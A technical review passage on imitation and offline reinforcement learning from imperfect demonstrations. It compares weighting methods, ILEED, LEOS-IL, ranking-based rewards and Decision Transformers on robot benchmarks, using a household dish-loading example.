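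In one set of tests, some of ten expert runs were mixed into 1,000 random ones, and the rest were kept as trusted examples. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. With seven trusted runs, a simulated hopping robot scored 75 from cloning only the trusted runs, 3 from cloning all the runs and 87 from weighted cloning. With one trusted run, the scores were 24, 2 and 87. Weighted cloning did not work as well on every robot. With one trusted run, it scored 90 on a two-legged walker, but 26 on a four-legged robot and 3 on a running robot.

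*DemoDICE* (2022), by Kim, Seo and colleagues, trains a learner to stay close to the trusted demonstrations and, less strictly, to the full dataset. The method trains a classifier to supply a stand-in reward, fits a value network to that reward, and then runs weighted cloning, as described in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026). Staying close to all the data helps where trusted examples are sparse, but pulls the learner toward bad behaviour when most of the data is bad. In Xu and colleagues' hopping test with one trusted run, DemoDICE scored 38. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) loosens DemoDICE's constraint and reports average gains of over 30% across 22 settings with very poor extra data.

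No weighting rule was best in every test. DemoDICE and the method of Xu and colleagues each did well on only one of Li and colleagues' two tests, while weights equal to the plain frequency ratio did well on both.

Any method that weights demonstrations by their similarity to an expert's can also undervalue good demonstrations that look different. For example, someone who loads the dishwasher perfectly, but from the opposite side to the expert, gets a low weight. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) makes this criticism and instead favours demonstrations that outperform the policy learned so far.

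Learning without trusted examples is riskier. Xu and colleagues tested an older method that weights each action by its probability under a previously cloned policy. This gives more weight to whatever most demonstrators do, and when most runs were random, the hopping robot scored about 2.

### Inferring skill from who gave each demonstration

Developers often know who gave each demonstration without knowing how good anyone is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) use that information in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Their method, ILEED, assumes one good policy $\pi^*$. In situation $s$, demonstrator $i$ follows it with probability $\rho_i(s)$ and otherwise picks one of the $|A|$ possible actions at random:

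$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

The skill $\rho_i(s)$ is computed from two learned vectors, one for the abilities the situation requires and one for how much of each the person has. Training adjusts the policy and the skills together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every skill equals 1, ILEED reduces to plain cloning. When actions are continuous, it represents lower skill as a wider spread around the good policy's actions.

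In an example adapted from the ILEED paper, a wine glass can go in three places. Ana puts it in the right place 40% of the time and in each wrong place 30% of the time. Ben's figures are 80%, 10% and 10%. Cloning them equally gives 60%, 20% and 20%. ILEED can do better by treating Ben as fully skilled and giving Ana a skill of 1/7. This reproduces both people's behaviour exactly, with Ben's policy, which is right 80% of the time, as the good one.

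The data fit a second explanation equally well, in which the good policy is right every time, Ben's skill is 0.7 and Ana's is 0.1. No amount of data from this one situation can separate the two explanations, because lowering everyone's skill by the same factor offsets a sharper policy. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it, and here the skill levels are not. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the good policy becomes identifiable if the abilities needed in different situations overlap enough to rule out such rescaling, and if the learner already knows what those abilities are. In this example the ambiguity does little harm, since both explanations agree on the best place for the glass.

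Errors that most people share are a bigger problem. Suppose glasses belong on the top rack. Ana puts them there 90% of the time, while Ben and Carla put them on the bottom rack 90% of the time. ILEED cannot represent someone who is consistently wrong, because its least skilled demonstrator chooses at random. If the top rack is treated as correct, both Ben and Carla must be modeled as random, and the average loss is 0.57 per decision. If the bottom rack is treated as correct, only Ana is modeled as random, and the loss falls to 0.45. Training therefore favors the bottom rack and gives Ana, the only good demonstrator, a skill of zero.

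When errors are random, ILEED can learn well even if a large majority of demonstrators are bad. Beliaev and colleagues simulated ten demonstrators on an obstacle course, one following a trained policy 99% of the time and nine following it 1% of the time. The average reward was 0.18 for plain cloning and 0.91 for ILEED, close to the trained policy's 0.95. In another test, each of three demonstrators had mastered one of three consecutive tasks and acted almost at random on the others. ILEED scored 0.70, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for cloning. This result depended on skill estimates that varied by situation; with one fixed estimate per demonstrator, ILEED scored 0.19.

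The gains on human data were smaller. On Square, robomimic's nut-fitting task, ILEED averaged 66.4% success across seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. With all six operators' data, where differences in skill should matter most, both scored 78.0%. The improvement came from smaller groups, including pairs of operators of similar rated skill, so better skill estimates may not fully explain it.

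### Two behaviours and a question for an expert

People's mistakes are often habits, which ILEED's random errors describe badly. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Imitating the Imperfect*. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions:

$$d_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, d_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, d_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

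Here $d_i$ is the frequency of each situation and action in demonstrator $i$'s data, and $\alpha_i$ is that person's skill. The bad behaviour can be anything, including a consistent habit.

LEOS-IL has no labels for good and bad actions, so it learns from who produced each one. Suppose two people give equal amounts of data, with skills of 0.9 and 0.1. A clearly good action came from the better demonstrator with probability 90%, and a clearly bad one with probability 10%. If good and bad actions are assumed equally common beforehand, an action with probability $x$ of being good came from the better demonstrator with probability $0.1 + 0.8x$. LEOS-IL trains a scoring network to output $x$ and uses a fixed formula of this kind to turn $x$ into a prediction of the demonstrator's identity, so the identities are the only labels it needs to train the scores.

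The formula depends on each person's skill, which is unknown. LEOS-IL starts with random guesses between 0.1 and 0.9 and uses them to train the scoring network. It then sets each person's skill to the share of their examples that score above 0.5, and repeats both steps. Bad initial guesses can reinforce themselves because the method learns from its own labels. If the estimated skills end up nearly equal, the method discards them and starts again.

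A demonstrator's identity is less informative when the demonstrators have similar skill. With skills of 0.15 and 0.05, the better demonstrator produces 75% of the good actions and 47% of the bad ones, so the classifier can use a gap of 28 points instead of 80. If the skills are equal, there is no gap.

The data also can't show which behaviour is good. In the wine-glass example, LEOS-IL can separate top-rack from bottom-rack behaviour, but two explanations predict exactly the same recordings. Either the top rack is correct and the skills of Ana, Ben and Carla are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, or the bottom rack is correct and their skills are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. An expert can settle which explanation is right by looking at one glass, and LEOS-IL then keeps or reverses all its labels. A bad habit shared by the majority therefore doesn't have to mislead LEOS-IL, as long as someone else behaves differently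 and the expert answers correctly. Pan, Lu and colleagues used five such queries in their main experiments and found that one worked nearly as well.

One query can reverse all the labels but cannot fix a wrong division into two groups. The model gives each person a single overall skill level, so it cannot represent Ana being better with glasses and Ben being better with pans. It also does not account for harmless differences in style. If Ben is left-handed, the classifier can identify him by how he reaches for a plate, and the method may treat that difference in reach as a difference in quality.

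### Practising against the learned score

After this offline stage, LEOS-IL lets the agent practise in a simulator and rewards it for actions with high scores. Because this online feedback comes from a learned scorer, there is the usual risk that the agent finds behaviour the scorer overrates. LEOS-IL therefore retrains the scorer repeatedly. Each round adds the agent's latest behaviour as examples of bad actions, along with blends of that behaviour and the best-scoring demonstrations. LEOS-IL then picks a new set of best-scoring demonstrations.

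Treating the agent's behaviour as bad makes sense early on but becomes wrong as the agent improves. LEOS-IL stops choosing new demonstrations once the set has almost stopped changing. Removing this rule cut the reward of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from 6,085 to 2,130 when the demonstrators' skills varied widely, and from 5,932 to 1,018 when their skills were all low.

Pan, Lu and colleagues tested the full method with six simulated demonstrators. Each mixed actions from a fully trained policy and an early, weaker version of it. The demonstrators' skill levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the second, so only a tenth of the data in the second test was good. The last column of the table gives the results of GAIL, an older method in which an agent practises until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. GAIL had an unfair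 advantage because it was trained on only the good demonstrations.

| Simulated robot | Skills | Cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 21 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
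| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL came close to GAIL's results on clean data when the demonstrators' skills varied widely, but fell further short when all of them were poor. In the test with widely varying skills, it earned 90% as much reward on Ant as the policy that supplied the good actions, but only 55% as much on HalfCheetah.

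Cloning and ILEED were trained without a simulator, which accounts for some of their deficit. But GAIL trained on all the demonstrations did use the simulator, and it reached only 1,387 on Ant in the wider test. The timing of measurement also lowered the offline methods' scores. On Swimmer in the same test, ILEED's best policy during training scored 345, more than LEOS-IL's 305, but its last five policies averaged 17. A developer with no simulator would have trouble finding that best policy.

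The offline stage estimated widely spread skills almost perfectly. When skills were low, it ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated their skill, giving Walker2d's demonstrators values between 0.18 and 0.29 when the true values were 0.05 to 0.15. Between 43% and 79% of the examples it labelled good were actually good, depending on the robot. After the online stage, that share rose to between 88% and nearly 100%.

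Some of that improvement came from information a developer would not normally have. Pan, Lu and colleagues used the true share of good data to decide how many of the best-scoring examples to keep. When they kept 20% of the data in Ant's low-skill test instead of the correct 10%, the reward dropped to 1,757. Keeping only 5% barely changed the reward, so a low guess is safer. The demonstrators were also artificial mixtures of exactly two policies, which matches the model's assumptions, and human demonstrators may fit those assumptions much less well.

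### Rewards learned from rankings

Some methods from 2019 and 2020 try to learn what the demonstrators were aiming for and then do it better than they did. T-REX takes demonstrations that people have ranked and trains a reward function to give higher totals to the higher-ranked ones. An agent then learns to maximise that reward. If the top-ranked demonstrations finish faster than the others, the learned reward may favour going faster than any demonstrator did.

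D-REX does not need humans to rank the demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, then runs that policy with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones. It ranks the noisier runs lower and trains a reward function on pairs of runs with the Bradley–Terry formula, using each run's total reward as its score.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) points out a flaw in this loss. For three runs with rising noise, the loss is lowest when the middle run's total reward is halfway between the other two. The loss on a pair falls more and more slowly as the gap in reward grows, so two equal gaps give a lower total loss than one large and one small. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%, although 1% noise usually does little harm.

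SSRR estimates how performance declines as noise increases. It first learns a rough reward and policy from the demonstrations, adds noise to the policy, and scores the noisy runs with the rough reward. It then fits an S-shaped curve to those scores and trains a new reward to match the curve. Across ten games and simulated robots, an S-shaped curve fitted the true decline in performance with an average $R^2$ of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption.

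On three simulated robots, the reward SSRR learned had correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 with the true reward. D-REX's correlations were about 0.85 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Ant. The paper gives two values for D-REX on the hopping robot, 0.797 and −0.023, so the size of SSRR's advantage there is unclear. Policies trained with SSRR improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, and those trained with D-REX by 39% to 89%. A real robot trained with SSRR returned table-tennis balls 32% faster than its human teacher, with 40% more topspin.

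Pan, Lu and colleagues later questioned D-REX's assumption that more noise always makes a policy worse. Beliaev and colleagues' experiments contain a counterexample, a door-unlocking policy that scored 0.87 without added noise and 0.90 with 10% random actions, because the noise freed it when it got stuck. Pan, Lu and colleagues also note that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before practice begins, so the reward may be unreliable in situations that only the improving agent reaches.

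Adding noise cannot reveal a mistake that the demonstrator makes consistently. If the clone always puts glasses on the bottom rack when they belong on the top one, random actions will sometimes put them in the right place. D-REX ranks those runs lower, so the learned reward can favour the bottom rack. SSRR has the same weakness, because its curve also assumes that quality falls as noise increases. People ranking the runs for T-REX could notice the mistake if they know where the glasses go.

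### Choosing demonstrations by their effect

The skill shown in a demonstration can differ from its value for training. The most direct way to test that value is to retrain the policy without the demonstration and see whether it does better. Testing each of 300 demonstrations this way takes 300 extra training runs, and each new policy needs many trials to reveal a small difference. *Influence functions* estimate the effect with less computation by calculating how slightly lowering one example's weight would change the trained model. The method in *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* also accounts for the effect on the policy, adjusting the classifier that sets the weights so that the policy trained with them performs better.

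Removing flawed demonstrations can hurt performance more than keeping them. In the robomimic results that Beliaev and colleagues used for comparison, cloning with memory succeeded on 66% of Square attempts when it learned from the two best operators. Adding the two middling operators raised this to 74%, and adding the two worst raised it to 78%, though the last gain is within the variation between training runs. Keeping only the best operators' demonstrations would therefore have lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points, although collecting more demonstrations from those operators would probably have helped more than adding the others'.

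The value of a demonstration also depends on the learner. In Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments, data from inexperienced operators hurt plain behavioral cloning but helped the version with memory, so a filter tuned on the plain version would have discarded data that the version with memory could use.

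## Sequence models told what return to aim for

Filters and weights reduce the influence of poor demonstrations. When the recordings include rewards, a learner can instead keep every episode and label each action with its return, the total reward that followed it. The learner then models what people do before high returns and before low ones, and its user asks for a high return. Such a policy is called *return-conditioned*. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, a transformer trained on recorded episodes.

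### One training step and one evening's use

The Decision Transformer represents each time step by three tokens: the return still to come $\hat R_t$, the situation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. An episode becomes a string of these triples in order of time. The return still to come is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the last one, $T$:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T$$

Suppose someone loads four plates, breaks a glass and loads four more, for a return of 3. The return label is 3 at the start, falls to −1 just before the breakage and jumps to 4 just after it. The last four plates are labeled 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same as if nothing had broken. The labels on the first four are too low because they include the later mistake.

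In a training step, the algorithm draws short stretches of recorded episodes, typically 20 to 50 steps long. The network turns each token into a vector and adds information about its time step. Its attention layers then combine each position with earlier ones, but never with later ones. At each situation token the network predicts the action that followed. For continuous actions, training reduces the squared error over the $K$ steps of the stretch:

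$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\big\|a_t-\pi_\theta(\hat R_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t})\big\|^2$$

For discrete actions, the method uses the logarithmic cloning loss instead. It is therefore behaviour cloning with two extra inputs, the recent history and the future return.

To use the trained model, someone chooses a target return, such as 8 for eight plates. The robot performs the predicted action. When the first plate reaches the rack, the reward of 1 reduces the target to 7, and the new target and situation are added to the sequence. This repeats until the episode ends. But if the robot breaks a glass when four plates are left, subtracting the reward of −5 raises the target from 4 to 9, more than the robot can earn from the remaining plates.

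The model also sees its earlier targets, which differ from the current one only by rewards already received. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that the current target is enough and that including the earlier ones makes performance worse. The history of situations and actions can also cause problems, because during use it comes from the model's own behaviour. On a maze task in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026), these histories drifted away from the training data and stayed away for long stretches, which is a form of the compounding error found in plain cloning.

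### Why poor episodes need not hurt

With enough data and the logarithmic loss, the best policy reproduces the data's own distribution of actions, given both the situation and the return that followed. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) describes this distribution as the core of the whole family of methods. If the model uses only the current situation and return, Bayes' rule splits the distribution into two factors:

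$$p(a\mid s,\hat R)=p(a\mid s)\cdot\frac{p(\hat R\mid s,a)}{p(\hat R\mid s)}$$

Plain behavior cloning learns the first factor. The second raises the probability of actions that led to the return $\hat R$ more often than average.

The demonstrator in the earlier example takes the right action 60% of the time in a ten-step task where one mistake ruins the episode, so about six episodes in a thousand succeed. If each success has a return of 1 and each failure a return of 0, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always acts correctly, because the successful episodes contain only right actions. The 994 failures affect only what the model does when its target is 0. Conditioning also removes the systematic error at step seven, where the demonstrator's most common action was wrong, because that action never occurs in a successful episode.

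The method can therefore correct random and systematic errors in the actions, provided that the rewards are right and that success depends more on the actions than on luck. Its weakness in this example is that it learns good behaviour from only six episodes. A real network also shares parameters between return labels, so the failed episodes can still interfere, or help by showing the model more of what the kitchen looks like.

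Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid game in which the agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. All the training data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, plain cloning succeeded 1.4% of the time and the Decision Transformer 71.8%. With 10,000, the Decision Transformer reached 94.6%. Cloning only the successful episodes did about as well as the Decision Transformer, at 69.9% and 95.1%.

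### Asking for more than the data contain

Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer's returns rose and fell with the target when the target was within the range of the data, and on some tasks matched it almost exactly. Users usually want better results than the demonstrators achieved, but no training example is labeled with a return above that range, so the loss does not determine what the model does with such a target. In the video game Seaquest, a high target produced a better score than any episode in the data.

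Other networks can perform badly when given such targets. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) showed that a plain two-layer network conditioned on returns or goals could compete with transformers and Q-learning. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) trained that network and a Decision Transformer on recordings of a simulated walking robot in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. When most of the recorded episodes had low returns, the plain network performed best with a target near the best recorded return and got steeply worse as the target rose further, while the Decision Transformer's performance stayed level.

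They suspected that attention lets the transformer ignore a return token it cannot use. To test this, they merged each return and situation into a single token, making the return hard to ignore. The modified transformer followed the target closely, but its performance deteriorated once the target left the range of the data. The original model's performance therefore seems to stay level because it ignores an excessive target rather than meeting it. This is still useful, since an unreasonable target, such as the 9 after the broken glass, may do little harm.

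Training can give a plain network similar protection. Nguyen and colleagues added random positive amounts to the return labels of the best episodes while keeping the recorded actions as the correct answers, so the network learned to treat an excessive target like a high one. They also sampled high-return episodes more often, without discarding the rest. Together, the two changes raised performance on the walking tasks by 18% for the plain network and 8% for the Decision Transformer.

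### How Q-learning spreads a wrong estimate

*Q-learning*, the main alternative, estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ that will follow each action in each situation. It trains each estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. Each estimate is thus built on another estimate. Suppose three possible actions are all worth 10, but the network rates them 13, 10 and 8. The maximum picks out the 13, and the estimate for the step before becomes about 3 too high. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 82% of the original error would reach the estimate for twenty steps earlier if nothing corrected it. The error also spreads to other episodes that pass through the same situations.

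An agent that can practise finds out that an action is overrated by trying it, which an offline learner cannot do. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) therefore lowers the value estimates for actions that the data do not cover, a form of *pessimism*.

In a Decision Transformer, a wrong reward changes only the labels of earlier steps in the same episode. The model can still make bad predictions, but training does not use one prediction as the target for the next or search for the action with the highest estimate. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is why their method works without pessimism. However, a high reward in one episode also does not raise the labels in other episodes, which limits what the model can learn from partial successes.

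### Rewards that arrive late

The original evidence for robustness came from a test with delayed rewards. Chen and colleagues used recordings of a simulated hopping robot and moved each episode's whole reward to its last step. The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, the "replay" data include everything such a policy did while learning, and the "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert behaviour. The last column comes from *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the test.

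| Data | Decision Transformer, usual rewards | Decision Transformer, delayed | CQL, usual rewards | CQL, delayed | CQL, delayed, repeated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 | 42.4 |
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 | 73.9 |
| Replay | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 |

The Decision Transformer originally scored 107.3 against CQL's 9.0, but CQL did far better in the repeat and slightly beat the Decision Transformer on two of these three datasets. Delaying the rewards still hurt CQL on other robots. Across three robots and three kinds of data, it cut CQL's average score from 83.6 to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's fell only from 77.5 to 76.6.

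Every reward in this test is correct, so the test measures sensitivity to when rewards arrive, not to errors in them. The change may also put Q-learning at a disadvantage, because Q-learning assumes that the current situation contains everything needed to predict future reward, while the final reward depends on the whole episode. CQL scored 19.9 and the Decision Transformer 6.7 on a maze designed with sparse rewards, which avoids this problem.

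In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) replaced the rewards of a simulated four-legged robot with a mark of 1 for the best quarter of episodes and 0 for the rest. The Decision Transformer beat two Q-learning methods on only one of four datasets, the medium-expert mixture, where it scored 120.6 and CQL scored 103.4. It had scored 90.2 on that mixture with the usual detailed rewards, so a simple good-or-bad mark can work better than a precise return. But on replay data, the mark lowered its score from 88.1 to 66.3.

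### Poor, random and human data

Bhargava and colleagues also sorted the walking and hopping robots' episodes by return and varied how many each method could use. When they started with the best episodes, CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse episodes greatly reduced plain cloning's performance and sometimes reduced CQL's, but never reduced the Decision Transformer's.

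Another experiment doubled the size of the datasets by adding data with random actions. The Decision Transformer and CQL each lost less than 10% on average, and cloning generally lost more. But CQL lost nearly all its performance on one robot-arm task and almost doubled it on another. Purely random episodes are an easy case for return labels because their returns are obviously low.

Human demonstrations gave the opposite ranking. On robomimic, the robot-arm benchmark with six operators of varying skill, cloning had the highest average success rate on all eight combinations of human data. With all six operators' demonstrations, it succeeded 79.6% of the time, the Decision Transformer 72.2% and CQL 26.5%. With only the inexperienced operators' data, the success rates were 59.5%, 52.4% and 5.8%.

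Return labels could help little here because each human demonstration earned the same reward for finishing the task, whether it was clumsy or skilful. A reward that also penalised time or missed grasps would have distinguished them. When Bhargava and colleagues added random behaviour to a proficient operator's demonstrations, the returns varied again and the Decision Transformer outperformed behaviour cloning.

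### Corrupted records

A dataset can also misreport good behaviour. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) altered 30% of the recorded situations, actions or rewards. In the random version, they shifted each number in a situation or action by up to one standard deviation and replaced rewards with numbers between −30 and 30. In the adversarial version, they searched for the shifts that received the lowest scores from a trained value network, and reversed the signs of rewards. They deliberately kept most of the datasets small, using 10% of the replay data for three walking and hopping robots and 1% of the expert data for three robot-hand tasks, but used the full datasets for three kitchen tasks.

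Return labels don't directly protect against corrupted action records. Dropping a glass lowers an episode's return, but recording a good action incorrectly leaves its return label high. Random shifts in the recorded actions average out to zero, so with enough data the squared-error loss still leads to roughly the right action, but adversarial shifts may not average out.

The table gives average scores over the nine tasks. "Robust Q-learning" is an earlier method designed for corrupted data.

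| Corruption | Cloning | Robust Q-learning | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situations, random | 27.2 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Actions, random | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Rewards, random | 38.9 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |
| Actions, adversarial | 6.3 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 45.3 |

Cloning ignores rewards, so corrupting them leaves its score at 38.9, the same as on clean data. Random errors in the actions lowered that score by 12 points, and adversarial errors lowered it by 33. The ordinary Decision Transformer scored almost as high with randomly corrupted actions as cloning did with clean ones.

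The Robust Decision Transformer adds three components. The first, *embedding dropout*, sets a random 10% or 20% of the numbers in each token's vector to zero during training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Deleting whole recorded values worked less well, because corrupted episodes contain too little information to lose more.

*Gaussian weighting* reduces the influence of examples that the model predicts badly. An example with prediction error $\delta$ gets the weight

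$$w = e^{-\beta\delta^2}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02. This weighting works if corrupted actions are the hardest to predict. It also reduces the weight of correct but unusual actions, such as a rare recovery from a slip, and leaves nearly full weight on bad habits that most demonstrators share.

The third component, *iterative data correction*, starts halfway through training because the model's early predictions are unreliable. It finds recorded actions or rewards whose prediction errors are far above average and permanently replaces them with the model's predictions. By the halfway point, 80% to 90% of the actions it flagged could be corrupt. The method does not correct situations, which have many more dimensions and are harder to predict.

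Xu and colleagues added each component separately on three tasks. All three components helped, and Gaussian weighting generally helped the most, but combining them worked best. The robust model also predicts rewards in addition to actions. Predicting rewards helped when situations or actions were corrupt but could hurt when rewards were. Gaussian weighting helped plain cloning much less, raising its average over all the random tests only from 31.1 to 33.7.

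The sequence models' advantage over Q-learning depends partly on the datasets being small. With the full data for the three walking and hopping robots, robust Q-learning averaged 47.0 under random corruption, close to the Decision Transformer's 48.9 and not far below the robust Decision Transformer's 53.3. Robust Q-learning beat both when actions or rewards were corrupted, but fell far behind when situations were. It may also have needed longer training on the full data than it received.

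### Does cloning the better episodes do as well?

If a high target mainly makes the model imitate good episodes, a developer could delete the others and use plain cloning. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) tested this *filtered cloning* on delayed-reward versions of the walking and hopping tasks and on machine-generated robot-arm data. A small network was trained to imitate only the 10% of episodes with the highest returns or, where rewards marked success or failure, only the successful episodes.

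Filtered cloning averaged 78.2 on the walking and hopping tasks, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of nine datasets. On the robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 89% of the time and the Decision Transformer 86%. These gaps are small relative to the variation between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the methods performed equally well. But filtered cloning used about half as many parameters and a third of the training time.

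Omori and colleagues argue that when rewards only mark success or failure, a return label only identifies which episodes are good. The ten-step task supports this, since a policy conditioned on success learns exactly the same actions as a clone of the six successful episodes. The original Decision Transformer results were also consistent with this view. Over eight datasets with the usual rewards, Chen and colleagues measured 56.7 for cloning the best 10% of the data and 56.1 for their own model. They noted that finding the best percentage requires trying the resulting policies, although the later study did well with a fixed 10%.

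Filtering for the best episodes works less well when data are scarce. On the video game Breakout, with 1% of a large dataset, cloning only the best 10% of the data scored 28.5, cloning all of it scored 138.9, and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5. The weaker episodes contained useful information in that case. Filtering the Decision Transformer's training data also lowered its average score on the walking and hopping tasks from 75.4 to 72.9, though it helped slightly on the robot arm.

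To separate the effect of the return labels from that of the network, Bhargava and colleagues trained a transformer without the labels. All the models saw only the current step, so the results don't measure the value of seeing earlier steps. The table shows success rates in percent on robot-arm tasks.

| Task and data | Small network, no label | Transformer, no label | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
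| Lift, machine-generated | 65.3 | 77.9 | 96.0 |
| Can, machine-generated | 64.7 | 48.7 | 92.8 |
| Can, six people | 86.0 | 93.3 | 95.3 |
| Square, six people | 52.7 | 18.7 | 21.3 |

On the machine-generated data, which mix good and bad episodes, the return label added 18 and 44 points. On the human data, where the labels did not vary, it added only 2 or 3. Replacing the small network with a transformer helped on two of these tasks and hurt on the other two, especially on the human Square data. Robustness to poor episodes therefore comes mainly from knowing their returns, and when good episodes are plentiful, filtering by return works about as well as using a return label.

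The transformer matters more when a task depends on history. In Pong, removing the return labels lowered Chen and colleagues' score from 106.1 to 85.2, while removing the history lowered it to 2.5. But Bhargava and colleagues found no benefit from history on the walking and hopping robots. With corrupted data, Xu and colleagues likewise found that the kitchen tasks relied more on history and the walking and hopping robots more on return labels. A transformer policy also improved robust Q-learning, especially on the robot-hand tasks, so some of the resistance to corruption seems to come from the network.

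The corruption study did not test filtered cloning, which might struggle with corrupted data. Wrong rewards would make the filter keep some of the wrong episodes. With corrupted actions, the filter would leave fewer examples to average out the errors.

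## Limits of return-conditioned models under chance, recombination and online training

Return labels help a model learn from poor episodes only when high returns come from good actions. A high return can also come from luck or a weak opponent, and the label is the same in each case.

### The luck problem

Suppose the household robot can carry plates one at a time, which always earns 6. It can also stack them all and make a single trip, which earns 10 one time in five and 0 the other four times, when the stack falls. Stacking therefore earns 2 on average. Someone records 100 evenings, half with each method, which gives 50 returns of 6, ten returns of 10 and 40 returns of 0.

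A user who wants the best result asks the trained model for 10. Every recorded evening with that return was a gamble, so Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{gamble}\mid 10)=\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0}=1$$

The model always gambles and earns an average of 2, half the demonstrators' average. More recordings would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Cloning the best 10% of episodes has the same fault, since those are the ten winning gambles. Q-learning averages the wins with the losses, so with enough data it values the gamble at 2 and chooses the safe trips.

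Asking for 6 would solve the problem here, but the user would have to know that 6 is the best dependable return. In some tasks, no target works. Suppose, in an example adapted from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, that demonstrators use a careful grip in 10% of episodes and a hasty grip in the rest. The careful grip succeeds 90% of the time and the hasty grip 10%, so each accounts for nine successes in every hundred episodes. A model asked for success uses each grip half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. That is well above the demonstrators' 18%, but the careful grip alone would reach 90%.

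### When return conditioning works

The same paper proves a guarantee for tasks with little randomness. Let $f$ be the target return, $H$ the number of steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting situation, whose return equals the target. If the target also falls by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer, then with unlimited data the model's expected return $J$ satisfies

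$$f-J\le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

When nothing is random, the right-hand side is zero and the model achieves the return its user requests, provided that return occurs in the data. Requesting the best possible return then gives the best possible policy. Randomness does more damage when the target return is rare, because luck can then account for a larger share of the episodes that reached it. If $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 1%, luck could account for all of those episodes, so the bound provides no guarantee.

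Even in a deterministic task, high returns can be too rare to learn from. Suppose the first action leads to one of two branches. In the better branch, the rewarding action gives a reward of 1 and the demonstrators take it 10% of the time. In the worse branch, it gives 0.5 and they take it half the time. A return of 3 requires three rewarding actions in the better branch, which has a probability of 0.1%, or six in the worse branch, which has a probability of 1.6%. A model conditioned on a return of 3 is therefore more likely to take the worse branch. It would favour the better branch only for returns too high for the worse branch to produce, and in a 20-step task it would take around ten billion episodes to see one. A value-based method such as Q-learning needs examples of the individual actions and their results, which are far easier to collect.

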